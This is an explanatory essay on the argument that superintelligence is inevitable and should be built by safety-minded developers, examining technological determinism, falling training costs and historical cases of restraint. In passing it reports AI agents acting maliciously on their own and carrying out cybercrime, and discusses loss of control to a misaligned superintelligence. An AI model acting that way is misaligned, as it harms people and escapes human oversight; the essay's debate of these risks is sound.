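# The belief that superintelligence is inevitable and must be built by the right people

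## The argument and the claims it rests on

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run three of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. All three companies kept building AI. The most common explanation is the argument that the technology is dangerous but somebody will build it whatever they do, so it is better that they build it than somebody worse.

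The gap between what developers fear and what they do drew wide attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was right, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Seven weeks later Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) highlighted the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of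 “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion worth of shares.

The percentages are personal judgements, and they do not all measure the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% for human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, and 25% from Amodei for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's older range of 10–25% was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. People often repeat that range as his odds of extinction, though a great many people could survive such a catastrophe.

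Some critics doubt that the fear is sincere. They think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor incumbents. Axios' reporters spoke with dozens of insiders over months and came to think the alarm was genuine. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies push ahead. But people can profit from a sound argument, so their motives don't show whether the argument is right.

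### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies set the threshold in different places, and the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, deliberately define AGI loosely as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers often switch between the two terms, partly because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

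Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. As the blogger Sean Goedecke explains, a misaligned superintelligence might kill people incidentally, without hating them, much as a road crew paves over an anthill.

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its day, so which companies qualify changes over time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed thresholds that include spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

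By December 2026 recursive self-improvement had become part of Anthropic's business plan. In January AI was already doing 90% of the programming for the company's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and in October Anthropic told investors that its models were doing more and more of its research, including safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but the article also mentions recent AI agents that acted maliciously on their own. If the companies are right about the pace of progress, the decision about superintelligence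 will come within the next few years and will be largely theirs.

### Four claims and a conclusion

Anthropic has set out the argument more fully than most. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document the company uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's position "peculiar" because it thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet develops it. They see this as a "calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they argue, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The bet rests on four claims.

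1. The inevitability claim: someone will build superintelligence, whatever any one actor decides.
2. The power claim: superintelligence brings so much benefit, danger or advantage that no one can safely ignore it.
3. The better-hands claim: some developers or countries would build it more safely, or use it better, than others.
4. The influence claim: one must be at the frontier to affect how the technology turns out.

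The conclusion is "so we should build it".

All four claims are easy to find in developers' writing. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei borrows a question from the film *Contact* and asks how a civilisation survives its technological adolescence without destroying itself. In passages published by Axios, he calls this stage a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and expects humanity to gain "almost unimaginable power". The better-hands claim is at least as old as OpenAI, whose founders worried in early emails that whoever controlled AGI could become a dictator. For the influence claim, Askell and Carlsmith say that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

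In the inevitability claim, "any one actor" means that no single company or government can prevent superintelligence by holding back, which leaves open whether all of them together could. Askell and Carlsmith seem to have this modest reading in mind, because they write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Someone who holds this view can build at full speed and still consistently ask for a joint slowdown, as Anthropic did when it told City AM that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. But someone who thinks that even a united world could not stop superintelligence has no reason to seek a ban.

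### What happens without each claim

Suppose the inevitability claim is false, and superintelligence will never appear unless this company, or a handful like it, builds it. The other claims could all still be true: the technology would be immensely powerful, careful people would build it better, and only builders would have a say. But a company that fears the technology might kill everyone could remove the danger by not building it. To go ahead, it would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk, which is a different argument and a much harder one to make to people who never agreed to take that risk.

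The argument's urgency depends on the claim about power. If superintelligence were just another useful product, someone who expected rivals to make it badly could buy something else or leave the problem to consumer law. They could still make money by building it themselves, but they would have no duty to do so.

The better-hands claim is that developers differ in ways that change the outcome, and that "we" are on the right side of the difference. Every company can assert the second part about itself, and they cannot all be right. Whether developers differ enough to matter depends on the danger. Who gets there first matters a great deal if the worry is a dictator or a reckless release, but a careful company and a careless one may arrive at the same result if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September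 2026, expects "we will permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, Axios reported. He made no exception for well-meaning builders. Hubinger's admission is awkward for Anthropic for the same reason, because the company's care helps only if it produces a working alignment method in time.

Only the influence claim rules out doing good from outside a frontier company. Even if superintelligence is coming, will be immensely powerful and would be better handled by careful people, those people would not have to build it themselves if they could steer it by writing laws, auditing companies or publishing safety research. Askell and Carlsmith assert less than the argument requires, since a company at the frontier could have "greater impact" while everybody else still had plenty.

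The claim would also fail if customers, investors and rivals left a frontier company little room to act on its principles. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach regards influence as the half of Anthropic's founding thesis that matters most. The company would compete on safety and so push its rivals to improve, which it calls a "race to the top". Rivals did adopt similar safety rules, but Dubach points out that pressure from regulators on all the companies at once could explain that just as well.

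People often rely on inevitability alone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who thinks that superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that one engineer's choices barely change the odds. The job also brings a fortune and the company of important people. Such an engineer can use inevitability as an excuse, on the grounds that joining does no harm. The developers have to show that joining does some good, and they need the other claims to do that.

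Rough arithmetic with imaginary figures shows how the claims fit together. Suppose careless developers would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful company 10%, and that entering the race gives the careful company a one in four chance of building the system that decides the outcome. If superintelligence is certain to come anyway, entering cuts the total risk from 20% to 17.5%. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that nobody would build it if the careful company stayed out, and that the company's entry makes it certain that someone will. Staying out then carries a 16% risk, and entering raises it to 17.5%. On these figures, entering reduces the risk only if superintelligence is more than 87.5% likely to arrive without the company's help.

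The better-hands claim corresponds to the gap between 20% and 10%, and the influence claim to the one-in-four chance. If either were zero, there would be nothing to gain by entering. The power claim is the reason a couple of percentage points would justify the effort.

The four claims together are not quite enough to support the conclusion. The argument also needs an assumption that its defenders seldom list, that joining the race does not make it much more dangerous. Another strong competitor may push the others to move faster, and if that added three points to the risk whoever won, it would outweigh the gain of 2.5. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of superintelligence, which some people would put first.

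### Who accepts which claims

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are the clearest example. They can support building superintelligence without relying on the developers' argument, because they expect the technology to do far more good than harm. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses those who warn of catastrophe as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", in remarks that Fisher and Severini quote. By opportunists he means chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out new competitors. On that view, a company that presents itself as the safest developer is trying to secure a place in a cartel.

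Advocates of prohibition accept the power claim and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban in the United States. A looser group of critics rejects the whole picture. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres see a political ideology in it. The economist Daron Acemoglu warned against "AI hype" in 2024, before the companies' own models had taken on a growing share of their research.

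| Position | Inevitability | Power | Better hands | Influence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded developers (Anthropic, Amodei) | Yes | Yes, for good and ill | Yes | Yes | Build it carefully |
| Accelerationists (Andreessen) | Usually | Yes, mainly for good | Not for a favoured few companies | Not needed | Build it fast |
| Advocates of prohibition (Yudkowsky and Soares, Sanders) | No | Yes, mainly for ill | No | No | Nobody should build it |
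| Critics of the whole picture (Gebru and Torres, Acemoglu) | No | Doubtful | Beside the point | Beside the point | Judge AI by its nearer effects |

The table simplifies the views of the people in it, but it shows a pattern that Fisher and Severini complain about. The people who argue publicly over whether advanced AI will save or destroy humanity already agree that it will transform the world, and the prior question of whether it will do so at all gets much less attention.

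Safety-minded developers hold views close to those of the people who would shut them down. Both groups think that superintelligence could kill everyone. A developer who came to believe that governments could prevent it would lose the main reason for building it. Askell and Carlsmith present the inevitability claim as a condition, introduced with "if".

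## Why people think superintelligence will be built whatever anyone decides

Many people treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled. Some think inventions appear when conditions are right. Others point to competition between countries, long trends in computing, or the falling cost of training AI. Most hold some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mostly adapts to it.

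People who call superintelligence "inevitable" mean different things. They may mean only that it is possible, because no law of physics forbids it (a few critics doubt even that). They may mean that it is likely as long as companies and governments keep competing the way they do now. Or they may mean that it is certain, either eventually or soon. *On Inevitability* (2026) suggests attaching a number of years to the claim, so that "10-inevitable" means certain within ten years. A developer who says "if we don't, someone else will" needs that number to be small, because there is no hurry to beat a rival who would build it in 2150.

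### Inventions that arrive more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, 2010).

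Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would very probably still have had telephones if Bell had given up. People who think superintelligence is inevitable apply the same logic to AI and argue that a company that shuts down only leaves the discovery to someone else.

A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, though. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies about a 2.5% chance of being beaten over a whole project. Researchers who tracked nearly every new protein structure found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of them. Clancy then supposes that a discovery's finder drops it. If everyone else together has a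 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, it is more likely than not that nobody will have made it twenty years later. But more people work on problems they know to be important, so the yearly chance for those may be higher. If it is 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had worked on the invention or at least described a version that might have worked. For 72, or 38%, there were several successes or near-successes. That is well below the "almost all" that the law professor Mark Lemley takes from earlier surveys in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, but far above the rate for ordinary research. Superintelligence is a prominent problem, so the higher rates for major inventions are the relevant ones. At those rates, it is very hard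 for one company to believe that its absence would stop the technology.

These counts of simultaneous inventions are much weaker evidence about what would happen if everybody tried to stop. They include only inventions that somebody made, so they leave out any that humanity decided against. Bell and Gray were both hurrying to patent the telephone, and no government tried to stop them.

The sociologist Robert Merton, whom determinists often cite, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, because historians mostly know about the people who succeeded. Merton warned funders who hoped to save money by backing a single team that, with fewer people at work, a discovery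 may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. A treaty that limited AI research would deliberately use the same effect.

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly admits that convincing proof of inevitability would require re-running history and getting the same result each time. The Cold War was a rough substitute because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians partly apart. Clancy recounts that the mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Two large groups of very able people had gone decades without reproducing each other's results.

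### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general form of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectured that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He compares research to pouring sand into a very large box. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues. Neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

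Bostrom calls this a conjecture because it could be false. Some physically possible capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though research in general continued. A ban on superintelligence that held permanently while the rest of science continued would be an example of the second case. Nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture already assumes that it would. Anyone who expects a ban to fail needs a separate reason, and the best one available is that breaking the ban would take less and less effort as the surrounding science advanced.

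The conjecture also applies only if technological development continues, and development could stop if civilization collapses. It gives no dates, and it concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. Humanity might find cures and cheap energy by other means and never build a superintelligence, unless superhuman reasoning itself counts as a basic capability.

Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. The economist Robert Heilbroner drew a similar distinction in *Do Machines Make History?*, using the example of Hero of Alexandria, who invented a steam engine long before anyone put one in a mill. Bostrom also doesn't think that people should hurry. Someone can believe that all these capabilities will eventually be obtained and still care a great deal about the order. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he defends differential technological development, which means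 slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

### Competition between societies

Competition may explain why technology has a direction of its own even though people make all the decisions. If one society adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed and its neighbor refuses, the neighbor eventually copies the technology, falls under the adopter's control or loses its influence. The societies that remain influential are therefore the ones that adopted the technology, whatever people wanted at the start.

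The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this mechanism in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and named it military-economic adaptationism. In his account, a village or a company can do as it likes for years, but military and economic rivalry narrows the options for whole societies. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had already applied this idea to AI in 1993, arguing that superintelligent machines would bring such a great advantage that people would do anything to be first.

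This argument strongly supports the claim that superintelligence is likely under present incentives. It shows that superintelligence is inevitable only if the technology rewards the people who adopt it. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would ruin them along with everybody else, and *On Inevitability* points out that the resulting economic growth would not go to humans. Competition weeds out bad choices when some societies fail and others survive to learn from them, so it can't correct a mistake that leaves no survivors. Until then, rulers race because they believe they would benefit from winning, and that belief can change. Chinese leaders are as able as American ones to understand that a machine might destroy them both, though it is harder to say whether either side would trust the other enough to stop.

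### The Mechanize debate

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, make an especially bold case for determinism. *The future of AI is already written* bases this case on simultaneous invention and competition. It describes technology as a tree that people have "discovered, not forged", in which each invention depends on earlier ones. The founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley more than to a captain steering a ship, because they think barriers can delay technological development but can't change where it leads.

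Barnett and colleagues cite as part of their evidence that when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they and the Aztecs had been separate for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They also estimate that there was first enough computing power to train GPT-4 around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it. They accept that societies can do without a technology such as nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but think that no society can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it.

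Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI startup, compares this to the religious doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He points out in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. Greek craftsmen built a machine that computed the positions of heavenly bodies in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He also complains that nothing could refute the theory, because if humanity leaves a technology undeveloped, Barnett and colleagues can always reply that its advantages must not have been decisive.

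That complaint is partly fair. The theory is testable in principle, because people can often judge beforehand whether a technology would bring a large advantage. But Barnett and colleagues dismiss the restraint over human cloning because it has lasted only about one generation, and they never say how many generations would be evidence against their theory. They also quote Merton's view that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, but leave out the conditions he added two years later.

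Drago's best example is AI itself. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Wealthy donors paid for OpenAI's early work without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That estimate is hard to check, since other people might have made similar choices a little later, but the episode is some evidence against a fixed timetable.

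Other critics go further and argue that history is extremely sensitive to small groups and even to individuals. Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have followed. These critics think that small differences accumulate, so possible histories diverge rather than converge. For instance, Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was awkward to use with thousands of characters, and it transformed Europe first.

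Defenders of determinism accept that accidents affect technology but deny that they change its direction. They argue that people always need to produce goods and knowledge, that some tools do this better than others, and that a society that misses a good tool at first will come to it later. Printing with movable type did eventually spread. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat, because the supporting technology was missing. On this view, accidents and politics determine when a technology arrives and who benefits from it.

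The two sides hardly disagree about printing, since one is talking about the centuries in between and the other about the end point. Petrov's case is different because he may have saved the civilization that does the inventing, and so kept Bostrom's condition true, rather than changing the date of an invention. The determinists can't account for this unless they set catastrophes aside. Their reply also concedes a lot about AI, because if circumstances and choices can move a technology by a century or two, people in 2026 still have plenty to decide about what to build.

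The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes another assumption, that humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. He argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that a civilization able to act on shared intentions could choose its own path through the technology tree. Humanity is not yet very able to do this, but he thinks it has been moving in that direction.

### Trends and the laws of physics

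The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from history that progress as a whole is exponential. In his account, any one technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a successor takes over and improves faster still. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces it back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The historian Henry Adams made a similar argument in 1909, using the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

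Bostrom objected that exponential trends can end, and that Kurzweil had picked fast-moving fields. The performance of computer chips doubled every couple of years, while the world economy, which reflects every kind of innovation, took about 20 years to double. Bostrom also observed that the forecast date kept moving later by roughly a year every year. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, in 1993 Vinge expected one before 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil said 2045.

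That last remark now looks wrong. *On Inevitability* notes that AI went from barely stringing sentences together to carrying out cybercrime on its own in about five years, and many developers would now call 2045 a cautious guess. Even so, an accurate trend line records what people did with the money and chips they chose to put into AI, and the trend depends on their continuing to do so.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that formed in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, tries to ground inevitability in thermodynamics. Its founders borrow the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life, markets and AI as stages in this process and regard resistance as futile. But physics doesn't support that conclusion, because it allows many other ways to dissipate energy, including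 forest fires and economies without superintelligence. Thermodynamics also implies that humanity will eventually die out, but people don't base their decisions about the coming decade on that.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of AI by trial and reward, makes a more down-to-earth argument for what he calls succession from humans to AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton relies on the first premise to rule out a decision to stop, but it is the weakest of the four. Governments can make a treaty without forming a world government, so he would have to show that no treaty could hold.

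### Falling cost

*On Inevitability* challenges all these theories by questioning how something so centralized could be inevitable. According to the essay, there are in effect two companies at the frontier, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. Both are in the same city, and governments know where to find them. The best reply is that this centralization won't last, because small firms will soon be able to afford what only giant companies can afford today.

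Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would take about a sixth as many a year later, and a sixth of that the year after. The right-hand column shows a slower decline for comparison.

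| Years later | Operations needed if the requirement falls sixfold a year | Operations needed if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

If the original run cost a hypothetical $100 million, the same capability would cost about $17 million after one year and $460,000 after three, even if chips got no cheaper. A law that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would soon stop covering runs that could produce it. To keep the capability out of reach, lawmakers would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year.

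The requirement would probably fall more slowly if frontier research slowed. The current rate comes from a period in which companies were spending heavily on ways to reduce the requirement and could test ideas on enormous clusters of chips. AI now does part of that research, so a limit on advanced AI would slow it in a second way. If the requirement only halved each year, the drop that now takes three years would take nearly eight. The decline is unlikely to stop altogether, however, because nobody can unpublish the methods already in circulation, and people can do some of this work on modest machines.

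A more basic limit to the argument is that the sixfold figure describes capabilities somebody has already reached, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. If the frontier companies stopped short of one, a small firm would have to discover the method as well as afford the computation. Suppose building a superintelligence would take 10³⁰ operations with today's algorithms. Reducing that to 10²⁶ would take about five years at the sixfold rate, or about thirteen if the requirement halved each year.

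Controls on chips could lengthen those times. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. Even a model that is cheap to train needs many chips to run as thousands of copies or to carry out large experiments. Controlling research while chipmaking continues is dangerous, however. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, explains that more hardware allows cruder methods to work and gives a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. A pause that left chip factories running would therefore become more fragile each year. Falling costs are a good reason to expect any ban to need constant tightening, but even a ban that failed after twenty years would have delayed superintelligence by that long.

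### From "eventually" to "now"

People can easily slide from believing that superintelligence will come eventually to concluding that they may as well build it today. *On Inevitability* compares this to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

Clancy's arithmetic shows that a determinist could be right that someone will eventually build superintelligence but badly wrong about the next two decades. If the chance that someone builds it in any given year is *p*, the chance that nobody has built it after *T* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance is 10% under present incentives and that a treaty would cut it to 2%. The treaty would then raise the chance of getting through twenty years without superintelligence from 12% to 67%. Even with the treaty, the chance that someone builds it within two hundred years is 98%.

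Even the claim that superintelligence is certain to be built eventually depends on the yearly chance not dwindling away. If the treaty grew stronger with time, so that the 2% yearly chance halved every twenty years, there would be about a 45% chance that nobody ever built superintelligence. Bostrom makes a similar point about whether civilization could cycle between collapse and recovery forever. He writes that the cycle must break at some point unless the chance of breaking it shrinks towards zero fast enough.

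Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, but their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds it odd to recruit for something that will happen anyway, but there is no contradiction if the outcome is fixed and the date is not. Their case for acting now rests on a separate argument that full automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance and cures that extend billions of lives. If that is right, people should pursue it whether or not it is inevitable. Calling it inevitable mostly serves to set aside the wishes of people who would rather not. Developers who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone can't appeal to its benefits so easily, so their case for building it depends on rivals being close behind.

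A delay of decades would give researchers time to find the alignment method that Hubinger says Anthropic lacks, and governments time to build defenses and write laws. But people would die during the delay whom superintelligence might have saved. If waiting twenty years cut the risk of human extinction from 20% to 10%, it would save 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, on average. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over twenty years, so waiting would save more lives unless superintelligence built without the delay would have prevented more than two-thirds of those deaths. The case for waiting is much stronger if we also count the future generations that extinction would rule out.

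## What past technologies show about inevitability

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often leave valuable inventions alone for long periods. This should seldom happen if technology follows its own course whatever people want. Her list of technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

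Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as determinists suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. A huge benefit doesn't guarantee quick development, though AI in 2026 has far more money and talent behind it than antibiotics had in the 1930s.

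The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gathered a more varied set of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee canceled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas also includes AI itself. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. Other people later took up the goal, so abandoning a technology can be temporary.

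### How the researchers chose their cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It counts a technology only if someone could have expected substantial value from it but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists eleven that the group had not yet investigated.

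Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions left out anything that people had held back from, while these collections include only technologies that people held back from. Neither can be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. That would require listing the technologies that were tempting in, say, 1950, regardless of what became of them, and counting how many had been built by 2000. Maas also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it carries over to AGI, but calls those ratings subjective.

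Maas thinks most people underestimate how often states hold back from building a technology, because they remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed but hear little about the machines that were never built. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked. Sometimes they are right, in which case giving it up took no real restraint. The nuclear-powered airplane, for example, was abandoned partly because of its cost.

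A biased collection of cases can still show that restraint is possible, since one clear case is enough. The details of the best cases therefore matter more than how many are listed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), a colleague phoned Berg in June 1971 to object, because the virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

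Three years later, Berg asked other scientists to hold back too. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they had few data on the danger and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research.

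In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in July 1976 that set a level of containment for each kind of experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The most secure laboratories needed airlocks and showers, and some experiments required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

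A few states and cities passed laws on the research, but Congress never did. Scientists felt a professional duty to follow the guidelines, and the National Institutes of Health paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Private companies that took no government money also complied (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The pause lasted about seven months, and officials loosened the rules over the following years as experience showed that the dangers were small.

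Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed". That seems to be true of open research. But Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret program to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and the organizers had kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. Nobody at the meeting could have known whether Soviet military laboratories were pausing too.

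Berg doubted that the same method would work for later controversies, in which people had money at stake or deep ethical disagreements. In 1974 there was no gene-splicing industry to object. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later. The episode is good evidence that scientists can agree on a short pause while they write safety rules, but much weaker evidence that an industry with investors and customers would do so, or that anybody could make a pause permanent.

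### Human cloning and germline editing

Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but there is no confirmed case of human cloning. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that human cloning had been technically possible for over a decade. Many countries forbid it, but the United States has no federal law against it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration isn't binding. Norms and the danger to the child account for much of the restraint. A doctor who tried to clone someone would risk disgrace, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth.

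Few people want a clone. Grace thinks that cloning and genetic engineering could make a country more competitive, and finds it notable that countries have mostly avoided both without an explicit agreement. But the advantage would take a generation to arrive, because the children would have to grow up first. Governments can ignore a benefit that distant far more easily than one a rival might have next year.

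Germline editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier, biologists called for limits on it, and *Trust in Science* compares their campaign to the one that led to Asilomar. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

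China's punishment of He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, suggests that the norm against doing so was not just a Western one. But the punishment came after the births, because he needed only a small team and equipment that many laboratories own. The norm survived because the harm was limited to a few families and other scientists didn't rush to copy him.

### Biological weapons

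President Richard Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined, and it now has 188 parties. Imperiale and Casadevall say that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological weapon in the fifty years since the treaty took effect. They note that the treaty has no provisions for verifying compliance.

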